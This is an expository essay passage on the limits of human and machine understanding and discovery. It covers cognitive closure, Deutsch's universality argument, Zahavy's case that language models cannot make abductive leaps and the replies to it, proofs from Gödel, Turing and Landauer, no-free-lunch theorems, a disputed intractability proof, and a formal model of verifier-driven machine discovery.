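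The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human minds cannot solve some problems because they cannot form the necessary concepts. In Boudry's (2019) summary of the argument in *Human intelligence*, dogs and cats will never understand prime numbers, and human brains must have similar blind spots. McGinn's main candidate is the mind–body problem, the question of how physical processes in the brain produce consciousness. People know their consciousness through introspection, which does not reveal neurons, and they know the brain through observation, which does not reveal experience. McGinn believes that a natural explanation connects the two, but that neither introspection nor observation supplies the concepts for it.

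The psychologist Steven Pinker has some sympathy with this view, because there was no selection pressure for the brainpower to understand the wider cosmos. That is a reason to expect gaps in what people can understand, but it doesn't show where they are. Boudry points out that people discovered their own origins even though there was no selection pressure for that ability either.

A machine that formed its concepts from measurements or self-play instead of human text might grasp ideas that humans cannot, though it might then miss some that people can grasp.

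### Whether tools extend understanding

Boudry's main reply is that people do not think with their brains alone. Instruments turn X-rays and ultraviolet light into pictures, paper extends memory, and mathematics represents things that nobody can visualise. People also draw on what others know. He imagines alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans could never conceive of curved space-time. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has not changed since then.

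Notation can even lead people to conclusions they resist. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts how Einstein found in 1917 that his equations of gravity did not allow an unchanging universe filled with matter, and added a term to make one possible. In 1929 Edwin Hubble established that light from distant galaxies is stretched in proportion to their distance, which meant that the universe was expanding, as the original equations had implied.

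It is less clear whether tools give people understanding or only correct answers. Boudry notes that McGinn sometimes seems to mean that people will never find the true theory of consciousness, and sometimes that they might find it but never make sense of it. Quantum mechanics might be an example of a theory that people have found but can't make sense of. It makes extremely accurate predictions, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands it.

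One reasonable test of whether people understand an answer is whether they can use it without going back to its source. Someone who understands it can say what would change under other conditions, notice a wrong result and apply the idea to a new case. Physicists understand a good deal of quantum mechanics by this test, however strange it feels. A biologist who gets a protein's shape from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, may have the right answer but understand little about how proteins fold.

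People can also come to understand a machine's answer after it has been produced. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Anthropic model's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed. The construction was opaque at first, but people then worked out a geometric account of it and generalised it. Nothing guarantees that this will happen with every answer a machine produces.

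Boudry also discusses an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A dog cannot understand the question of whether there is a largest prime, whereas people can state the mind–body problem, which is the first step in investigating it. This weakens the comparison with animals, but people may still be unable to answer some of the questions they can ask. For example, Gödel's incompleteness theorems provide clear questions that a given set of axioms cannot settle. Boudry concedes that there may be other questions that people cannot even frame, and adds that nothing can be said about them. A mind with different concepts would be most useful for those questions.

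He suggests that research may slow down gradually rather than stop abruptly. Economists have measured falling research productivity, which would fit this suggestion. If he is right, a machine's speed could matter enormously even though people can reach every truth.

### Universal explainers

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, minds able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. In his account, people create explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and there is no limit on what the guesses can be about. He considers the belief that some part of nature is permanently beyond explanation no better than belief in the supernatural.

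The argument borrows from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine $U$ that can imitate any other computing machine $M$ if it receives a suitable description $p_M$ of that machine:

$$U(p_M, x) = M(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

A phone and a supercomputer can compute the same things, given enough time and memory. In 1985 Deutsch extended this principle to physics, arguing that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, a category that includes brains and any machine that thinks.

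Suppose a machine understood a theory that no person could. Its understanding would consist of some computation. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, so the only obstacles would be time and memory, and people can get more of both by using computers. People could therefore understand the theory after all. On this view, machines could be much faster than people and remember much more, but Bostrom's third form of superintelligence, quality, would reduce to speed and memory.

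The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is the move from carrying out a computation to understanding it, since Turing's equation guarantees only that two machines give the same outputs. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, without understanding a word. Deutsch's conclusion holds only if people can learn the machine's explanation as well as execute its steps.

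Hardware can also be capable of computations that the program on it will never perform. A locked games console contains a universal processor but runs only what its maker allows. Perhaps a dog's neurons could also perform any computation if suitably arranged, but dogs don't explain anything. Deutsch attributes this difference between dogs and people to the program that human brains run. His claim that this program has no blind spots is a separate conjecture, which the universality of computers does not support. The best evidence for it is the record of discoveries that Boudry describes, but that record contains only things people managed to understand, so it would not include an idea they could not understand.

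If a machine produced a theory whose predictions kept proving correct, and no expert could learn it even with years of teaching, that would be evidence for cognitive closure. Deutsch could still answer that the experts needed more time, so a decisive test is hard to imagine.

### Zahavy's case against language models

Deutsch's argument implies that a computer with the right program could explain anything, but not that today's language models run such a program. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that they do not. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a sketch in one of Einstein's letters. In the sketch, a scientist jumps from sense experience to axioms, which are the basic assumptions of a theory, and then deduces consequences to compare with experience. Zahavy describes the reasoning involved in terms that he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.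 Peirce's standard example was a bag of white beans:

| Kind of inference | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and this handful came from the bag | The handful is white |
| Induction | Handful after handful from this bag is white | All the beans in the bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and there are white beans on the table | The beans on the table came from the bag |

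Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule as abduction, and his argument depends on this more demanding kind. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that language models can choose the most plausible explanation from a set of known ones, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient. He denies that they can invent a cause that language has no template for yet.

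His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory a falling object obeys

$$m_i a = m_g g,$$

where $m_i$ measures how strongly the object resists acceleration and $m_g$ how strongly gravity pulls on it. All objects fall with the same acceleration $a$ only if the two masses are equal, and experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly in Newtonian gravity was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, for which astronomers blamed an unseen planet that they named Vulcan.

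A typical learning system changes its adjustable values $w$ by the rule

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \nabla L(w),$$

where $L$ is its prediction error, $\nabla L$ shows how the error changes with each value, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. When the error is close to its minimum, $\nabla L$ is close to zero and the values barely change. Zahavy argues that a system of this kind, trained on the observations available to Einstein, would have had no reason to rebuild space and time. It might have added Vulcan instead.

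Einstein began by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist releases several objects, the floor moves up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction, which means forming hypotheses by acting on a model, in this case an imagined bodily experience.

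Zahavy thinks a machine could have done much of the work on general relativity that came after Einstein had his physical principles. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected nearly correct equations because of a mistaken assumption, which took two years to find. A program that systematically tried dropping assumptions might have found the mistake sooner. But someone would first have had to supply those principles, and Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of reaching them.

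Zahavy proposes a world model as the remedy, meaning a system that simulates an environment and responds to actions within it. A video generator shows a falling apple because apples usually fall in the videos it learned from. An agent can intervene in a world model such as Google DeepMind's Genie, and a more consistent version might let it cut a lift's cable and observe the result. He limits this remedy to the physical sciences.

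### Replies to Zahavy

Einstein had almost no error signal from measurements, but by Zahavy's own account he had one from theory. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while electromagnetism works through fields, and Einstein found this division unacceptable. Zahavy grants that a machine could detect such a contradiction but argues that choosing the right new axioms is a different task. That task is harder, but it still provides feedback, because each proposed set of axioms either removes the contradiction or fails to. Shalyt and colleagues propose using contradictions as the error signal for revising provisional axioms.

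Several critics deny that scientific abduction requires a body. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that a good diagram can reveal a relation that other representations hide, and that using the diagram takes no body even if people with bodies invented it. He describes a model that received a figure from a theory about the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the theory's central structure was equivalent to one astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the equivalence. If the account is accurate, this case refutes the claim that scientific abduction always requires a body, though Farmer does not treat it as evidence of general creativity.

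*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) suggests that Einstein's first step towards general relativity was to recognise that two quantities physicists already had were the same. Recognising that two known structures are the same may therefore be a greater achievement than it seems. The paper also relays an objection from a critic named Zheng-Xin, who points out that Feynman later derived the same field equations from special relativity and quantum theory by a largely deductive route. Einstein could not have taken that route in 1907, and Feynman knew which theory he was trying to reach, but his derivation does show that one can reach the theory without imagining a fall.

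Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of $E = h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ is a constant. No bodily experience suggested this to him. They also claim that the data did not suggest it, which is doubtful because Planck had already found a formula that fitted the measured spectrum of radiation, and he introduced the units of energy to derive it. His case is therefore poor evidence about discovery without data, though it is good evidence against the need for a body.

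In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested one step of the jump, giving up the natural answer when it no longer works. They gave models part of a small mathematical structure to complete. In the simplest construction, one starting element leads through a hidden set to one final element, and the natural completion has one element in the hidden set. The researchers then required an operation on the hidden set that moves at least one element, returns every element to its place when applied twice, and fixes the element reached from the start. They allowed the hidden set at most three elements. With one element, there is nothing to move, and with two, the element that isn't fixed has nothing to swap with, so the set must have three elements, one fixed and two that swap.

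Three commercial models gave the natural completion in 106 of 108 trials without the extra requirements, and the correct unusual one in 159 of 162 trials with them. Some other models did badly with the requirements, but almost never because they gave the natural answer, which appeared only once in 13,300 such answers across all fourteen models. The task is only modestly difficult, since a simple program solved the six smallest cases in about two seconds each. More importantly, the researchers supplied the requirements, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which requirements a new theory should meet.

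AI systems' success at proposing hypotheses has not settled the dispute either. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) reports that laboratory work has confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses by Co-Scientist, an AI system for scientific research, but such results could come from the ordinary kind of abduction that Zahavy already concedes to AI. The question may also be too broad. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that mathematical invention involves several distinct abilities, such as borrowing analogies from science and connecting distant fields, and that competence in one probably does not carry over to the others.

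Even if every step of Zahavy's argument is correct, it limits only one kind of machine. He proposes another kind as the remedy, so he evidently does not think that artificial minds in general are unable to jump. Balani and Panda's alternative diagnosis also limits only one kind of machine. They argue that language models with fixed values lack a physical mechanism that would penalize an error heavily enough to force them to revise a rule. It is hard to see why the penalty must be physical, since Planck could have gone on believing classical physics without using any more energy. In any case, developers can build systems whose values change in response to their errors.

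### Variation, evaluation and retention

Richard Sutton describes discovery as a three-step process of variation, evaluation and selective retention (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*). A system produces different options, tests them and keeps the ones that work. On this account, it needs no special faculty for jumping to new ideas. Sutton finds the same process in evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning.

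Sutton argues that ordinary generative AI lacks the second step. It can imitate good work or produce something new at random, but it cannot identify which of its new ideas are good, so it loses them. This criticism does not apply to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, or to AlphaProof. AlphaGo can evaluate moves by whether they improve its chance of winning, and AlphaProof can test its steps with a proof checker. Sutton calls such systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery". He includes AlphaFold, though it fits his account less well because it learned to predict protein structures from known examples.

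Evaluation matters so much because even a small error rate can let through far more bad ideas than good ones. If one idea in 10,000 is good, a system that generates a million ideas will produce about 100 good ones. A perfect checker would accept exactly those 100. A judge who accepts every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones would let through about 10,000 bad ideas, so only about one accepted idea in 100 would be good. A proof checker is close to perfect in this sense, unlike a scientist's first impression of a new theory.

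Sutton's criticism therefore applies to a language model on its own, and much less to one connected to a proof checker or a set of tests. The Decoder notes that nobody knows how far such loops can extend beyond games, programming and other easily checked work. Sutton and Zahavy disagree about where new ideas come from, but both accounts run into difficulty when no available measurement shows that a new idea is better than an old one.

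### Where new frameworks come from

A new framework often fits the known data no better than the one it eventually replaces. Hendrik Lorentz explained the behaviour of light by supposing that objects shrink as they move through an invisible medium, the ether. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* points out that the two theories at first explained the known data about equally well, but Einstein's proved far more fruitful over time. In 1905, an evaluator that considered only fit to the data would have had no basis for preferring Einstein's theory. To prefer it, the evaluator would have needed to value simplicity or wait to see which theory proved more fruitful.

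The essay's broader claim is that AI excels at prediction within a framework but that such prediction does not produce new frameworks. James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of electrical and magnetic laws with four equations, which implied waves that nobody had yet detected and eventually led to radio. According to the essay, a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly without ever finding radio. Similarly, the nineteenth-century physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London were most common on low ground and blamed bad air, but the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. A machine trained on his records could have predicted where people would die without identifying the water as the cause.

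These examples show that accurate prediction on a fixed set of records is not enough to reach a new framework, but they do not rule out that prediction could sometimes lead to one. An experiment that changed the water supply but not the air would have separated Farr's explanation from the right one, and a machine that could choose experiments would not be limited to his records. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that a system that had to use the same internal representation to predict both planetary orbits and how gravity bends light might have to find something like relativity. Researchers can test this hypothesis.

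Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories. Category A contains new solutions and capabilities, such as AlphaFold's predictions. Category B contains new equations, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter that a program found in data. Category C contains new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. As of July 2026, they knew of no AI discovery in Category C. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which strange ideas deserve years of work, rather than to a lack of creativity, since a large search can easily produce new ideas. Good physicists make this judgment by a feel that they rarely write down, so models have little text to learn it from. Training also pulls models towards the consensus of a field, which makes revolutionary ideas look wrong.

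Strong Go players also judge positions partly by feel, and AlphaGo surpassed their judgement by learning from the results of games. So the fact that judgement is unwritten does not in itself prevent a machine from learning it. But a game of Go ends with a clear result after a few hundred moves, whereas Einstein worked on general relativity for years before observations of starlight confirmed it. A machine that learned scientific judgement from results would need many more completed examples than the history of physics contains, or faster substitutes for them. Shalyt and colleagues propose artificial worlds with hidden laws for a system to discover, and historical tests that withhold relativity from the training data. They suggest that if machines succeeded at these and still found no new framework for real physics, the obstacle might lie in physics itself, because the remaining theories may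 be too complex or impossible to test.

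## Mathematical proofs about the limits of learning and discovery

A proof can set a limit on machines that nobody has built yet, provided they meet its assumptions. Some of the best-known limits apply to people as much as to machines, while others depend on assumptions that real learning systems may not meet.

### What a system of axioms cannot prove

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. He assumed that the system $F$ is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), that a program could list its axioms, and that it includes basic arithmetic. He then showed how to construct a sentence $G_F$ that is equivalent to the claim that $F$ has no proof of $G_F$:

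$$F \vdash G_F \leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Prov}_F(G_F).$$

If $F$ proved $G_F$, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts $G_F$. A consistent $F$ therefore has no proof of $G_F$, which makes $G_F$ true. Adding $G_F$ as an axiom only produces a new system with its own unprovable sentence. Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent $F$ cannot prove its own consistency.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no machine is equivalent to a person. In their argument, a machine that can prove exactly the theorems of $F$ cannot prove $G_F$, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning sees that $G_F$ is true.

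The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that $G_F$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove that too. To assert $G_F$ outright, the person has to know that $F$ is consistent. She may well know this about a simple system, but so could a machine with stronger axioms. If the system matched all her own reasoning, she would have to know that she never contradicts herself, and mathematicians sometimes believe false proofs. Gödel suggested only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are unsolvable for people, and perhaps both. Even this weaker claim assumes idealised people. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) supports the specialists, including Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman, who were concerned about assuming that people are infallible.

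The theorems therefore do not limit machines more than they limit people. A system that has to prove everything in Lean can prove only what follows from Lean's axioms, and the same is true of a mathematician who accepts only those axioms. Both can adopt new axioms, at the risk of being wrong.

### What no program can decide

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program $H$ could do this, someone could write a program $D$ that reads the text of any program $p$, uses $H$ to find out whether $p$ stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, $D$ would stop if and only if it did not stop. That is impossible, so $H$ cannot exist.

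A program that searches for a proof by passing every string of symbols to the proof checker Lean may run forever if no proof exists, and no general method can determine when to stop the search. Both people and machines can settle many individual cases. People would have an advantage only if their brains did something that no computer can simulate. Penrose has proposed that they do, but nobody has identified an undecidable problem that people can reliably solve.

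A problem that a program can solve in principle may still take too long. Limits on how fast problems can be solved are often less certain than Turing's theorem, because they depend on unproved assumptions such as the exponential time hypothesis, which is now in dispute.

### The energy cost of computing

Computation also has a physical cost. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least

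$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. According to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), an experiment confirmed this limit in 2012. At body temperature it is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

It is hard to say how far the brain is from this limit, because researchers disagree about how much computing it does. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts the energy of one nerve impulse at 23.28 trillionths of a joule, which is enough to erase 7.8 billion bits at the limit. If each impulse erases only one bit, the brain uses billions of times more energy than the limit requires.

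*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain almost at the limit instead. It estimates that the brain performs $6.24 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations a second and assumes that each erases 128 bits. That would take at least 2.37 watts, and the brain uses only about 3 watts for computing and communication. But the estimate treats the brain's work as high-precision arithmetic, and there is little reason to do so. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a figure of $10^{16}$ calculations a second on 10 watts. If each calculation must erase 100 bits, the brain uses about 3,500 times the minimum power.

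Ordinary computers also use thousands of times the minimum energy, but their designers have more ways to approach or avoid this limit. The limit falls with temperature, so at 3 degrees above absolute zero it is about a hundredth of what it is in a living brain. A reversible computer, which never erases information, can in principle avoid the limit altogether. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that any computation can be made reversible, but the known general methods need much more memory or far more time. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, adds that correcting errors also takes energy.

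Quantum mechanics sets a far higher limit on computing speed. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that one kilogram of matter, converted entirely to energy, could perform about $10^{51}$ operations a second. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Physics limits every mind, but it allows machines far more computation than a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature.

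### No method is best for every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, concern methods of search. A search method tries candidates one at a time and uses their scores to choose what to try next. The theorems assume that there are finitely many candidates and scores, that the method never repeats a candidate, and that every possible assignment $f$ of scores to candidates is equally likely. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

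$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where $d_m$ is the list of scores after $m$ tries. In other words, all methods do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem. Wolpert also proved a related result about learning from examples.

For example, suppose each of three boxes either contains a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. A fixed method opens boxes 1 and 2. An adaptive method opens box 1, then opens box 2 if box 1 contained a coin or box 3 if it was empty. In the table, 1 means a coin and 0 means an empty box.

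| World | Possible arrangements | Average coins, fixed method | Average coins, adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes 1 and 2 always match | 000, 001, 110, 111 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Boxes 1 and 2 always differ | 010, 011, 100, 101 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Any arrangement | All eight | 1 | 1 |

The adaptive method in effect assumes that boxes 1 and 2 match. It gains when they do and loses exactly as much when they don't.

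The theorems apply to brains as much as to computers, but they assume that all problems are equally likely, which makes them much weaker than they sound. Most possible problems have no pattern. If a table of scores is $n$ bits long, fewer than one table in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table, because there are too few short descriptions. An average over all possible problems therefore consists almost entirely of worlds in which nobody could learn anything. In the real world, by contrast, neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and the same physical laws hold from one day to the next.

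A learner's built-in expectations are called its inductive bias. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that every computable function has a good model, even though no single model is best for all of them. Image-recognition networks, for example, work well partly because their design suits the structure of natural images. The theorems do not show whether human expectations or a machine's are better suited to an unfamiliar science. Engineers can try many designs, whereas people cannot easily replace the expectations they evolved with.

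### A proof that human-like minds are too hard to learn

Guerzhoy's paper replies to a much stronger claim. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) sets out to prove that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. An intractable problem may be solvable when it is small, but the time needed soon becomes astronomical as the problem grows.

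The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her data are pairs of a situation $s$ and a human behaviour $b$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. She has to find a program of limited length for an algorithm $A$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

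Here $B$ contains all possible behaviours, $B_s$ contains those a person might show in situation $s$, and $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be as small as one over a fixed power of $n$. If people might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With $n = 100$ and a margin of $1/n^2$, Dr. Ingenia needs a success rate of only 1.01%, and her method may fail on most attempts.

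The proof depends on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples $(x, y)$, where $y$ is a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most $k$ bits predicts $y$ perfectly, or no program that short does appreciably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable to tell which, given the standard but unproved assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution. The argument then runs as follows:

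1. Suppose that a fast learning method $M$ solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give $M$ the samples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with $x$ as the situation and $y$ as the behaviour.
3. Run $M$ many times, test each resulting program on new samples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of $M$ has a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats guessing, so enough runs will almost certainly find one. If no perfect program exists, no program of the permitted length can beat guessing. Running $M$ repeatedly would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so $M$ cannot exist.

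Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be mere "decoys" of human minds. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, van Rooij calls human-level AI impossible, and Guest predicts that natural resources would run out long before anyone came close. These claims go beyond the theorem, even if the proof is sound. An intractability result shows how quickly the required computing resources grow with the size of a problem, but it doesn't establish how much energy a problem of any particular size would need.

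### Guerzhoy's objection

The proof goes wrong in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method had to work only on human behaviour, but the proof uses it on any distribution that a fast program can sample. A method that works on human behaviour may not work on all of these distributions. Guerzhoy shows that the same argument would also prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, although machines already do this. It would even rule out learning whether a picture's average brightness is above a certain value.

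The appendix to the original paper does require $M$ to learn under every distribution. The proof can work with that requirement, but it then shows only that no method can quickly learn every function that is easy to compute. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, and this result does not apply to human behaviour in particular.

To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that its particular structure is hard to learn. Parts of it certainly are, since nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but we can infer little about human minds in general from that example. People also carry out most complicated procedures on paper, and a machine that saw the intermediate steps could learn the procedures more easily. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like cognition unlearnable,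 and doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable. His objection seems to me decisive against the proof as it stands.

### Evolution and childhood

If no practical process could learn human-like behaviour from examples, children could not learn it either. Yet within a few years a child learns to speak Japanese far better than chance from a limited sample of other people's speech. The obvious explanation is that she inherits a brain suited to the task. If so, a suitable inductive bias makes the problem tractable, and the proof does not rule out a machine having one too.

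Evolution must then have produced the bias without solving Dr. Ingenia's problem, because it had no set of human behaviours to match. It kept whatever survived, and human behaviour is what one line of descent ended up with. The theorem therefore does not make evolution impossible, and engineers could avoid the problem in a similar way, by searching for any capable mind instead of a copy of the human one. AlphaGo did not have to reproduce human play to beat human players, so even a valid proof that machines cannot imitate people would not show that machines cannot surpass them.

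### A model of machine discovery

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a process that many current systems use to find new results. Their model has a set $\mathcal{K}$ of true results within a larger set of candidates, some of them false. In each round $t$ the system goes through four steps:

1. It generates $N$ candidates, producing candidate $x$ with probability $Q_t(x)$.
2. A verifier accepts a true candidate with probability $r_t$ and a false one with probability $\delta_t$.
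3. The system adds the accepted candidates to its archive.
4. Developers retrain the system on the archive, which gives new probabilities $Q_{t+1}$.

If $\mathcal{K}$ is finite and the archive starts without errors, four conditions guarantee that the system will eventually find every true result, with probability 1. It must never lose a result it has found. The verifier must accept each true result with at least some fixed probability, and must never accept a false one. Finally, each undiscovered result $k$ must keep getting enough chances to appear:

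$$\sum_t \left[1 - (1 - Q_t(k))^N\right] = \infty.$$

Each term in the sum is the probability of generating $k$ at least once in that round. If that probability stays at one in a million, the sum is infinite and the system will find $k$ eventually. If it halves every round, the sum is finite and the system may never find $k$. The verifier can reject true results quite often, because they will come up again, but a false result that gets into the archive stays there. The theorem gives no time limit, so finding $k$ could take longer than the age of the universe.

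### How early successes can crowd out later ones

Retraining can break the condition on repeated chances. In the simplest version of the model, each candidate receives a score $s_t(x)$, and retraining changes its probability by

$$Q_{t+1}(x) = \frac{Q_t(x)\,e^{\eta s_t(x)}}{Z_t},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the change and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that results in the archive score 1, everything else scores 0, and $\eta = \ln 2$. Each round then doubles the probability of an archived result relative to an undiscovered one.

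Say that an archived result starts with a probability of 10% and an undiscovered one with 0.01%, a thousandth as much. With 100 candidates a round, the chance of ever generating the undiscovered result is at most

$$100 \times 0.001 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots\right) = 0.2.$$

However long the system runs, it has at least an 80% chance of missing a result it could have produced at the start. This lock-in is related to model collapse but happens even if everything in the archive is true.

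The remedy in the model is to anchor each update to a fixed base distribution $B$, which might come from the original model or from continued training on its original data:

$$Q_{t+1}(x) \propto \left[\,Q_t(x)\; B(x)^{\lambda}\; e^{\eta s_t(x)}\right]^{1/(1+\lambda)}.$$

The sign $\propto$ means "in proportion to", and a larger $\lambda$ makes the anchor stronger. If scores never differ by more than $L$ and the system starts from $B$, then every probability stays between $e^{-C}B(x)$ and $e^{C}B(x)$, where $C = \eta L/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ in the same example, $C = \ln 2$, so the probability of the undiscovered result never falls below half its original value. After 1,000 rounds, the chance that the system has missed it is less than 1%, provided the verifier accepts it when it appears.

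Anchoring also limits how much the system can improve. In this example, the system can never make any result more than twice as likely as it was under $B$. A real system might prove a lemma that makes a hard theorem thousands of times easier to find, which the anchored model does not allow.

### Results the system cannot generate

The retraining rule multiplies probabilities, so it can never add a candidate to which both the generator and its base give zero probability. With an anchor, a zero in either one permanently excludes the candidate. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest introducing such candidates through random mutation, combinations of existing results, deliberate exploration of a wider set, or guidance from people.

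Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be too small to matter. If an argument needs 1,000 particular tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one half, the probability of the whole argument is about $10^{-301}$. Many wordings might express the same argument, but their combined probability can still be tiny. One way to understand the worked solutions that Cai and colleagues gave their models is that they made useful answers likely enough to appear in a few hundred attempts.

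### False results overtaking true ones

A fixed rate of error becomes more harmful as discovery continues. Let $M_t$ be the share of candidates that are both true and new, and $U_t$ the share that are false. When new results are rare, the false share of newly accepted results is approximately

$$f_t = \frac{\delta_t U_t}{r_t M_t + \delta_t U_t}.$$

To keep this share below a chosen limit $f$, the verifier's false-positive rate must satisfy

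$$\delta_t \le \frac{r_t M_t}{U_t}\cdot\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

Suppose 90% of candidates are false and the verifier accepts 90% of true ones. The table shows what happens as new truths become rarer.

| Candidates that are true and new | False share of new results, if the verifier accepts 0.1% of false candidates | Highest false-positive rate that keeps the false share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 1 in 900 |
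| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 1 in 90,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 9,000,000 |

A verifier that is adequate at first becomes nearly useless later. Retraining can make this worse, because the system learns from false results and produces more like them. A proof checker avoids the problem as long as the formal statement expresses what people meant. Laboratory tests, by contrast, sometimes give wrong results, and some scientific hypotheses would take years to test.

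Testing a candidate can also cost much more than generating it. If generating a candidate costs $1 and testing it in a laboratory costs $99, free generation would let the same budget cover only about 1% more candidates, so faster thinking would hardly help such a system.

### The rising cost of discovery

Even a perfect verifier does not prevent diminishing returns. Suppose that the system keeps finding some true results more often than others, and that the $j$-th most common one appears in proportion to $j^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. To expect to see the $D$-th result once, the system needs about $D^\alpha$ accepted candidates, most of which repeat earlier discoveries. If steady shares of its candidates are true and pass the verifier, the total cost of $D$ different discoveries grows as

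$$R(D) = \Theta(c\,D^{\alpha}),$$

where $c$ is the cost of generating a candidate and $\Theta$ means that the two sides stay within constant factors of each other. The law holds until the system has found a large part of everything it can find.

| $\alpha$ | Cost of ten times as many discoveries | Change in average cost per discovery | Time for discoveries to double if total computing doubles every year |
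|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 11 times | 1.1 times | 1.05 years |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times | 2 years |

Nobody knows the value of $\alpha$ for any real field. Avestimehr and colleagues assign 2 to elementary mathematics and 1.05 to open problems, but only as illustrations. The law also depends on the pattern of repeats, which in the anchored model comes from the base distribution. Retraining can change that pattern only by constant factors. A system that became steadily better at hard problems could follow a different law. The model also doesn't weight discoveries by importance, so calculus and a minor lemma each add one to $D$.

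These equations can also describe human research. Researchers return to familiar ideas, journals accept some false results, and students learn from what earlier researchers accepted. A machine may run this loop much faster than a scientific community, and so reach both its discoveries and its errors sooner.

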